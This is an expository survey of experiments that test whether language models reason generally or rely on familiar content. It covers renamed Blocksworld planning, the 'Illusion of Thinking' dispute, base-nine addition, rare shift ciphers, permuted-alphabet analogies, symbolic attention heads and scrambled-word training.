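Interference is only part of the problem. The model scored only slightly higher with the invented words than its 25 percent average on the 14 original sets without random strings. Removing the misleading meanings still left it far below its 96 percent with ordinary words.

QwQ-32B scored highest with the random strings because it recognized the task. It wrote that the task was Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw no such recognition with the other replacement words, and successful solutions with those words typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. They infer that a version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data, much as near-duplicates of school mathematics problems may be.

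The model fell back on what it knew only when given random strings, the input that looked most free of content. It is odd that it recognized these and not "attack" and "feast", the published words of the original Mystery Blocksworld. This is possibly because the example prompt replaces actions and relations but still calls the objects "Block A" and "Block B", and among random strings, "block" may be the only English word that hints at the subject. That cannot be a complete explanation, because it would apply to the invented words too.

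Even after recognizing the puzzle, QwQ-32B solved only 65 percent of the problems, about 30 percentage points less than when they were in ordinary words. Recognizing the puzzle gave the model a method, but it still had to keep track of which words had been replaced.

### Moving later representations to earlier steps

Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked for signs that the model works out what the strange words mean while it reasons. They collected the model's internal vectors at every mention of an action, averaged them over many problems, and subtracted the average for all actions. The result represents what distinguishes that action from the others.

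As the reasoning went on, the representations of "attack", "illuminate" and the other words used for picking up a block became more similar. They stopped converging after about 7,000 tokens, around the time the model typically switched from examining single actions to assembling plans. The model seems to have formed a representation of the action's role that depended less on the word used for it.

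Similar vectors do not show that the model uses them, so the researchers tried an intervention. They took representations from 7,000 tokens into successful solutions and inserted them between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of the reasoning on 100 other problems. At each mention of an action or relation, they replaced the current vector *h* with

*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

where *v* is the later representation, and then rescaled *h*′ to the length of *h*. If the later representations contain something useful, having them early should help the model.

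It helped a little, raising accuracy by an average of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in the three versions of the experiment with statistically significant gains. Representations averaged over several vocabularies worked better than those from the same vocabulary, which suggests that the useful part is not tied to particular words. The gain reached 11 points for the vocabulary that includes "attack", but only at the best of several layers, and some vocabularies showed almost no gain.

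The controls make the result harder to interpret. Inserting random vectors in the first ten or so layers also raised accuracy. The researchers think this disrupted the misleading meanings, which would fit the results for different words. From about the thirtieth layer on, swapping representations between actions helped about as much as giving each action its own. If it does not matter which action a vector belongs to, the gain in those layers cannot come from a better representation of that action. The significance tests were also one-sided and covered several layers. The convergence is clear, but I think the evidence that it causes correct answers is weak.

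Even without reasoning training, the base model's representations converged almost as well as QwQ-32B's when the researchers ran it on text QwQ-32B had written. Reasoning training seems to have taught the model to write enough for the convergence to happen.

### What a partial drop means

A model that loses some accuracy under new names may have relied on the meanings of the old ones. A reader of English knows from the word "stack" that one thing ends up on top of another and that the hand is then free. With "overcome", the model has to look this up in the rules. The model may also be planning the same way as before, but with more work at each step and so more chances to make a mistake. Both can be true, and a lower score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

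Suppose a model plans perfectly but makes an error looking up an unfamiliar rule once in 200 steps on average. It would complete a 16-step plan 92 percent of the time, since 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 0.92, but a 200-step plan only 37 percent of the time. The renamed problem has exactly the same solutions as the original, but the two are not equally difficult for a language model.

Reasoning models used more tokens or time when the words were replaced. QwQ-32B wrote an average of 3,633 tokens per problem with ordinary words and 16,186 with replacements such as "attack" and "feast". In the 2024 study, o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem with ordinary words, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

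These counts favor a mixed explanation. The models evidently relied on the familiar words, which had saved them a lot of reasoning. But they also solved many problems after working through the unfamiliar rules, and a model that had only memorized which words follow which would gain nothing by writing more. For Gemini, the extra reasoning made up for nearly all of the missing meaning.

The token counts also suggest that some attempts failed because they reached the token limit. Kharlapenko and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B at 24,576 tokens, and its attempts averaged 16,186, so a fair number must have come close to the limit. Rerunning the same problems with a higher limit would show how many of the failures were unfinished solutions.

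In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

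The two end columns differ by 11 problems, with 27 solved in one and 16 in the other. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 52 to 80 percent and 26 to 55 percent, so the order of neighboring columns is not meaningful. On two separate sets of 40 problems, the same model solved 30 percent of the set in ordinary words and 35 percent of the renamed set. The choice of problems can evidently matter more than the names, which is a good reason to compare versions of the same problems, as the main experiment did.

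Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the meaning of the words, since the structure of each problem stayed the same. Nothing else in the prompt changed, but the new words may have caused the drop by adding work. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens and was told to return only the final plan, so it had little opportunity to do what Gemini and QwQ-32B did. More of its plans also contained actions that were badly formed or that the rules did not allow at that point. Some of these errors may come from miswriting a meaningless name rather than from poor planning.

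### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Output limits and the choice of problems were also at the center of a public argument in 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that a program can make as large as it likes. The researchers, all at Apple, wanted to avoid contamination and to control difficulty. Besides Blocksworld, they used three other puzzles:

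- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row trade places by sliding and jumping forward, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

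The accuracy of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell to about zero on every puzzle once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the collapse mostly reflected the design of the experiments. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, it was a joke paper with the AI model Claude as its main author, and Lawsen had meant it as obvious satire. Some of its objections were still correct.

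One of them concerned output limits. Each additional disk doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, more than the models' limit of 64,000. The prompt also told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning, so even 12 disks may have been too many. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

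River Crossing had a worse fault. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, explain that the puzzle with *N* pairs and *k* seats in the boat has a solution only if

*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1

The original experiments kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. A score of zero on these puzzles is uninformative, because the scoring did not accept the correct answer, that no solution exists. A fair test of whether models can recognize impossible puzzles would have been interesting. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It identified only 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54.

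Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only puzzles that have solutions. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, although they present the result as evidence of strong reasoning. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken, and for 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. The number of pairs is therefore a bad measure of difficulty in this puzzle, in the critics' work as well as in the original study.

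The criticism applies much less to the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens by the estimate above, which is far below any limit. The first wrong move typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found that no answer was cut off. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently at about eight disks.

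These failures may not show a collapse of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move wrong with a probability of 1 percent. It would solve the puzzle with five disks (31 moves) 73 percent of the time, with eight disks (255 moves) 8 percent of the time, and with ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. Its success rate falls sharply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

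However, a constant error rate does not fit everything Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. The models also failed on much shorter puzzles, such as Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes only 24 moves. When the prompt spelled out the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same sizes as they did without it. They therefore probably had trouble carrying out a procedure rather than finding one.

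In response to the fault in River Crossing, Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models failed even with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. They suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger versions because these are rare on the web. That would suggest the models relied on memorized statistics, but the comparison with the Tower of Hanoi does not establish this, because a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing with a small boat requires some search. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved the three-pair puzzle with little effort, so the failure does not apply to reasoning models in general.

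Later results further weaken the claim of a fundamental barrier. Corrêa and colleagues checked a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote for an elevator problem and found no mistakes. This shows that a language model can carry out a procedure for far longer than the hundred or so moves at which the models of early 2025 failed. Running an elevator is repetitive, though, so the result does not show that GPT-5 could solve a Tower of Hanoi of the same length.

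## Permuted alphabets and rare ciphers

Renaming a planning problem changes only its words. Other tests keep the words but change a convention that people take for granted, such as the order of the alphabet or the use of base ten. The general procedure for solving the task stays the same, so a model that has learned it should be able to apply it under the new convention. A model that relies on steps or answers specific to the old convention should often fail.

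### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tests of this kind. One asked models to add two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base *B*, each column of a sum follows the rule

digit = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod *B*, with a carry of 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ *B*

where *a* and *b* are the digits in the column and *c* is the carry from the right. In base ten, 46 + 37 is 83. In base nine, the units add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the sum is 84. If no column reaches nine, both bases give the same answer, so only sums with a carry test the changed rule.

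A model could also fail because it overlooked the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes next, an easier question that still depends on the base. In base nine, the number after 38 is 40. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
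| Addition, direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, step by step after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly, so misreading the instruction explains little of its failure to add in that base. It also tended to score higher in more common bases. Without worked examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10.

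In the last row, sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand problems, so the improvement is evidence that GPT-4 was not just reciting sums. It evidently had most of what it needed for a general procedure but did not reliably use it without examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

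They also acknowledge that the versions may not be equally hard. Base eleven has an extra digit, and sums in base nine are sometimes longer. These differences seem too small to explain a gap of 77 points, but the problem is more serious in some of the other tests. For instance, to find a note in a melody played in an unusual key, a musician may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

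In the chess test, GPT-4 judged whether four-move openings were legal. With the normal starting position and step-by-step prompting, it was right 87.8 percent of the time. When the knights and bishops were swapped, its accuracy fell to 53.6 percent, barely better than guessing, although it correctly answered every question about where the pieces were.

GPT-4 is an old model that was not trained to write long chains of reasoning, but such training does not necessarily remove the gap in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two models trained with reinforcement learning scored lower when problems had rules that contradicted what the models had learned. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent.

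### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one *k* places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv". If A is 0 and Z is 25, a letter at position *p* decodes to

(*p* − *k*) mod 26

The method for decoding a shift cipher is the same for all 25 shifts, but three of them are much more common in web text. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums conventionally use 13. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would decode these three best because they appear more often in training data. They tested this on 100 sentences from a news site, telling the model which shift to use and giving it an example.

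GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3 percent with each of the 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult than both 1 and 3, so this comparison controls for difficulty better than base-nine addition does. Spelling problems can't explain the result either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 test words.

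GPT-4 had probably not memorized the sentences, because it could decode new text with a shift of 13. It had learned something general, perhaps a table that pairs each letter with another, but this method worked for only a few shifts. Its mistakes with other shifts were often fluent English. For example, it decoded the end of one sentence, "if they don't come, so be it", as "if there isn't cake, to be it".

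McCoy and colleagues also varied how likely the decoded sentence was. They replaced words in the news sentences with unlikely words of the same length, then shuffled most of the words to make a third, even less likely set. One sentence in that set was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones, even though decoding both sets requires the same letter substitutions.

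They explain this with Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

How common a sentence is matters only if the decoder is unsure of some letters. For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every sentence except the correct one. Suppose the letters favor the right word over a wrong one by 60 to 40. If the right word is also ten times as common, its probability is 6 / (6 + 0.4), or 94 percent. If the wrong word is ten times as common, the right word's probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 4), or 13 percent.

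People also favor likely sentences when they read smudged handwriting. GPT-4's preference for likely sentences therefore shows that its decoding was unreliable, but not that it was only guessing. The difference in its performance between cipher shifts is better evidence that it depended on the training text.

### Reasoning models and rare ciphers

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested o1-preview. Its accuracy was now about the same on common and rare versions of a task. For example, it was 100 percent accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent accurate at forming them from the second letters. It still did better when the correct output was more likely, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

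Scores near 100 percent can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but did better with 13 when the sentences were less likely. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the second-letter acronyms than on the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same. As with the renamed planning problems, the model could usually handle the unfamiliar version but had to do more work.

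Much of the improvement seems to come from writing out the steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had earlier models decode one letter at a time, which helped but left them far from perfect. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings and decoded a message correctly. When it didn't write out the mappings, it encoded a message incorrectly.

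That paper proposes shift ciphers as a benchmark that contamination cannot easily spoil. The 2023 results are a reason for caution, because a model may have seen some shifts much more often than others in training. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o got 36 percent of natural sentences exactly right in the best of three settings, and three open models got none right.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of writing better instructions for a model and found that it helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, some errors on rare shifts come from this one awkward step in an otherwise workable procedure. The method also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at low effort, so reasoning training had not completely solved the problem for them.

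### An alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w

In letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed, a solver applies a change in one string to another. If a b c becomes a b d, then i j k should become i j l. Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on these and other analogy problems in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), and it matched or surpassed people on most of them. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

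The ordinary alphabet is extremely common in training text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by inventing an alphabet that begins x y l k w. In this alphabet, if x y l becomes x y k, then y l k should become y l w. They also made problems that skip a letter, so that x y l becomes x y w.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, made other alphabets from non-letter symbols, and showed the alphabet being used in each prompt. On simple problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones.

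Harder problems added further differences between the example and the question, such as a reversed string or numbers in place of letters. The table gives average accuracy in percent across the ordinary and altered alphabets. The last two rows, and GPT-3's score in the second row, exclude the symbol alphabets.

| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
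| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People's advantage was largest on the simple problems. When problems had one further difference, people's accuracy also dropped substantially if the alphabet consisted of symbols. An unfamiliar alphabet can therefore hurt people too when the problem is hard enough.

### Does the new alphabet also test counting?

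In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered problems also require counting. To see that one letter comes two places after another in a permuted alphabet, a solver has to find both positions in the list, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in lists. The models might have understood the analogy but miscounted positions in the alphabet.

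They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. It solved 40 of 60 problems that used neighboring letters and 30 of 60 that skipped a letter. It used the code only to find letters' positions, which nobody had told it to do. It did about as well with a newly invented alphabet, so it had not memorized the published problems.

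One group of failures supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 got 9 of 10 problems wrong that required skipping a letter to extend a sequence. In those nine, it assumed the letters in the example were adjacent instead of using code to measure the gap between them. It measured the gap in the remaining problem and answered correctly.

Whether some of the other answers are errors depends on which rule counts as correct. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The official answer, j r q a h, puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet. Swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, but it gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46 percent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

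Each side's conclusion depends on a premise that its experiment does not establish. Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion requires that the new alphabet itself add little difficulty. They found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, and people's steady scores suggest that the extra work is easy for people. But a full problem requires several such steps, which may still be hard for a model.

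Webb and colleagues' argument holds only if finding positions is separate from analogical reasoning and the code helped with nothing else. The first condition is plausible, because GPT-4 still had to choose what to measure and how to use the result. The second is less certain, because GPT-4 could write out its reasoning in the version with code but had to give only its answer in the version without it. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. A version with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

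Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, relevant to both premises, used grids of digits with one missing entry, which the solver fills in by finding the pattern in the rows and columns. When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.0 percent to 79.2 percent. These puzzles did not require knowing the order of the symbols, so the result fits the view that unfamiliar symbols do little harm when the model does not have to find their positions.

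But when the missing entry was in a random place instead of always at the end, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 47.7 percent, while people's did not fall. This change requires no counting through an alphabet, so counting cannot explain every failure. GPT-4 could also identify where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple grid. When the gap is at the end, the answer is what comes next in the text, so the original format may have suited a model trained to predict the next token.

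In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave newer models 1,200 of the scrambled-alphabet problems. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Neighboring letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

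People had scored 51.5 percent on the problems that skip a letter. Long and colleagues do not report letting these models run code, so GPT-5.4 presumably worked out the positions in its own reasoning. An unfamiliar alphabet is no longer an obstacle for the strongest models, though this result does not establish how GPT-3 and GPT-4 approached these problems.

The exact scores deserve caution for two reasons. First, Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, and the problems had been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. Second, many of the weaker models' errors were on problems that require correcting a misplaced letter. In the versions that skip a letter, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 percent of these problems and GLM-5.3 solved 7 percent. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 problems of this type, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule, and some of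 the newer models' wrong answers may do the same.

### People also depend on content

Psychologists have long known that people reason worse when a problem's content is unfamiliar or conflicts with what they believe. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) includes the Wason selection task among its examples of these content effects. In a common version, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, a solver must turn over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The same logic is much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and most people then see that they should check the beer drinker and the child.

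*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models on logical problems and found that both answered more accurately when the content supported the correct inference. GPT-4 showed a similar effect in Wu and colleagues' logic test. With step-by-step prompting, its accuracy fell from 98.8 to 82.7 percent when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

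*Semantic Deception* (2025) describes one case in which the reasoning model o3 was given an addition problem written in misleading symbols. The model correctly identified the problem as 34825 + 6071 but answered 9496 instead of 40896, and a summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris as the answer to a question about the capital of France. The paper presents this as evidence that meaning interferes with arithmetic, but one case is not enough to distinguish interference from an ordinary mistake.

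People also score lower on unfamiliar content, so if a lower score proved that a solver had no general procedure, people would have none either. Some psychologists might accept that conclusion, but the test could not then show that models reason differently from people.

A simple calculation shows why the drop alone is ambiguous. Let *m* be the share of familiar problems that a model solves by means that work only under the familiar convention. Let *g* be the probability that its general procedure solves one of the others, and *h* the fraction of that success that survives the extra work of the new convention. Then

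familiar score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*

changed score = *gh*

Suppose the scores are 90 and 60 percent. The model may use no shortcuts and lose a third of its accuracy to the extra work (*m* = 0, *g* = 0.9, *h* = 0.67). Or it may use shortcuts on three-quarters of the familiar problems and lose no accuracy to the extra work (*m* = 0.75, *g* = 0.6, *h* = 1). The model has a general procedure in both cases, and the two scores are the same.

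Shifts of 1, 2 and 3 require nearly the same work, so extra work cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much worse at 2. A large part of its success at 1 and 3 must have been specific to those shifts. In base nine, worked examples raised GPT-4's score to 88.4 percent, so its low score without them understated what it could do.

### Attention heads that follow an abstract pattern

Researchers can also look for a general procedure inside the model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B patterns made of random tokens, so associations between the tokens could not help it complete them. The third token repeats the first in an ABA pattern, as in "plum desk plum", and the second in an ABB pattern. Given two examples and the first two tokens of a new triple, the model completed the triple correctly 95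 percent of the time.

The researchers traced the calculation through three groups of attention heads. Suppose the examples are "plum desk plum" and "river ink river", and the prompt ends with "chair seven".

1. At the third token of each example, symbol abstraction heads attend to the matching earlier token. They mostly pass on its place in the example, here "first", and not which token it is.
2. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attend to the third tokens of the examples and predict that the next token also belongs to the "first" role.
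3. Retrieval heads find the token with that role in the unfinished triple and raise the probability of "chair".

To test this, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token had a different role in each prompt. When they moved the output of a suitable head from one prompt to the other, the model's preference shifted toward the token with the other role. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same result.

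The second step resembles what induction heads do with literal tokens, but different heads perform it. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the prefix-matching score (0.13) but strongly with the measure for function-vector heads (0.82). The representations were not perfectly abstract, since they kept some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain some content effects.

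*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the same three groups of heads in smaller models and showed that they can be present even when accuracy is low. Gemma 2-2B was right 17 percent of the time with one example of the ABA pattern and 99 percent with ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their effect on the answer grew up to eightfold. Copying the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent.

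Some of this improvement may come from copying the answer, because the paired prompts shared tokens. Moving only the outputs of the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 67 percent. But in Llama 3.1-8B, the symbolic induction heads evidently carried the rule rather than the answer, because moving their outputs helped just as much when the prompts shared no tokens, raising accuracy to 83 percent on the ABA pattern.

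This is direct evidence that a model can have a general mechanism and still do badly on the task that uses it. The mechanism is simple because the answer is always one of two tokens already in the prompt. Wessel saw the same growth in the heads' effects on letter-string analogies such as a b c → a b d, where the model cannot just copy the answer. But that example uses the ordinary alphabet, so it does not show how a model works out a letter's position in a scrambled one.

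## Scrambled sentences and invented languages

A language model that writes "dogs in the neighborhood often bark" may have learned that a verb agrees with its subject, or it may have memorized that "bark" appears more often with "dogs" than with "neighborhood." To test knowledge of grammar separately from knowledge of likely word combinations, researchers have used grammatical sentences that make no sense and sentences whose words are shuffled. They have also invented languages whose rules a model has to infer from examples or read in the prompt.

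### Agreement in nonsense sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, giving the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model than the transformer.

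They collected sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree in number. They then replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A network passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find", so random guessing would pass half the time. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for a simple program that counts sequences of up to five words.

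| Language | Network, natural sentences | Network, nonsense sentences | Counting program, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The networks lost between 6.6 and 13.9 percentage points on nonsense. Italian speakers who took the same test lost 6.1 points, from 94.5 to 88.4 percent, so the loss in Italian doesn't show that the network relied on likely combinations more than people do. Some nonsense is also ambiguous. In an Italian phrase that means "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", both the people and the network treated "pedestrian" as describing the rules, which the scoring counted as an error.

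The English result is less reliable because it comes from only 41 natural sentences, and replacing the words made some of them easier. In "if you have any questions or need", the last word could be a verb or a noun, and random replacements are less often ambiguous in this way. Accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent on sentences with two joined verbs, but fell from 89.6 to 68.7 percent on sentences with a clause between subject and verb.

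Random words remove clues from meaning but keep the order of nouns and verbs, so a rule about position would still work. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) mentions the objection that the networks may just make every verb agree in number with the first noun. That rule gets "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks" right. As with the rule of thumb for carrying in addition, detecting it requires examples chosen to make it fail. In Italian, the network, like people, made more mistakes when words of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, which a first-noun rule alone would not explain.

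### Scrambling the test sentences

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) removed the word order instead. In their task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 scrambled versions of each pair, with no word in its original position. In one pair, the first sentence said that boats lie within feet of fashionable bars and restaurants, and the second said that there are boats close to bars and restaurants. RoBERTa, a transformer, still answered that the second followed from the first after both were scrambled.

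RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one of the 100 versions for 98.7 percent of the pairs. This figure is much less striking than it sounds, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random each time would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically 1. If RoBERTa had ignored word order completely, it would have given every version the same label as the original pair and scored 90.6 percent, its accuracy on the intact sentences. Its score was higher, so word order did change some answers. The models usually kept the same label after scrambling, which is better evidence that they relied mostly on which words were present.

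### Scrambling the training text

These models had learned from ordinary text, so they may have had some way of coping with scrambled word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned each version on standard language tasks with the words in normal order.

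The scrambled version scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the version trained on natural text. A version trained on words drawn at random by frequency, regardless of which words share a sentence, scored 18 points lower. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit of training came from learning which words occur together, a kind of memorized statistics.

But the models may have learned what they needed about word order from fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues scrambled the fine-tuning examples as well, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. They also tested grammar without fine-tuning, by comparing the probabilities the models gave to a correct and an incorrect word. On Wikipedia sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy was 91.2 percent after training on natural text and 59.0 percent after training on scrambled text. On sentence pairs written to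 test grammar, the figures were 88.1 and 70.7 percent.

The exception was Gulordava's nonsense sentences, on which the two versions scored 68.7 and 68.1 percent. Both scores had standard deviations above 11 points across training runs, and even the model trained on natural text was not far above chance. These results are too noisy to show whether scrambling hurt performance.

### What the shuffle left behind

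Shuffling may preserve some word-order information that researchers meant to remove. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into the pieces RoBERTa takes as input, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. Wherever the shuffle put "windowpane", "window" still came before "p" and "ane". Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that a model could learn from this that neighboring positions belong together.

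They looked for traces of this in the vectors that represent each position in a sentence, which are the model's only information about order. In the model trained on scrambled words, the vectors for nearby positions resembled each other in a regular pattern. They then trained small models on text that they shuffled after splitting the words into pieces. In these models, the pattern was weaker but still present.

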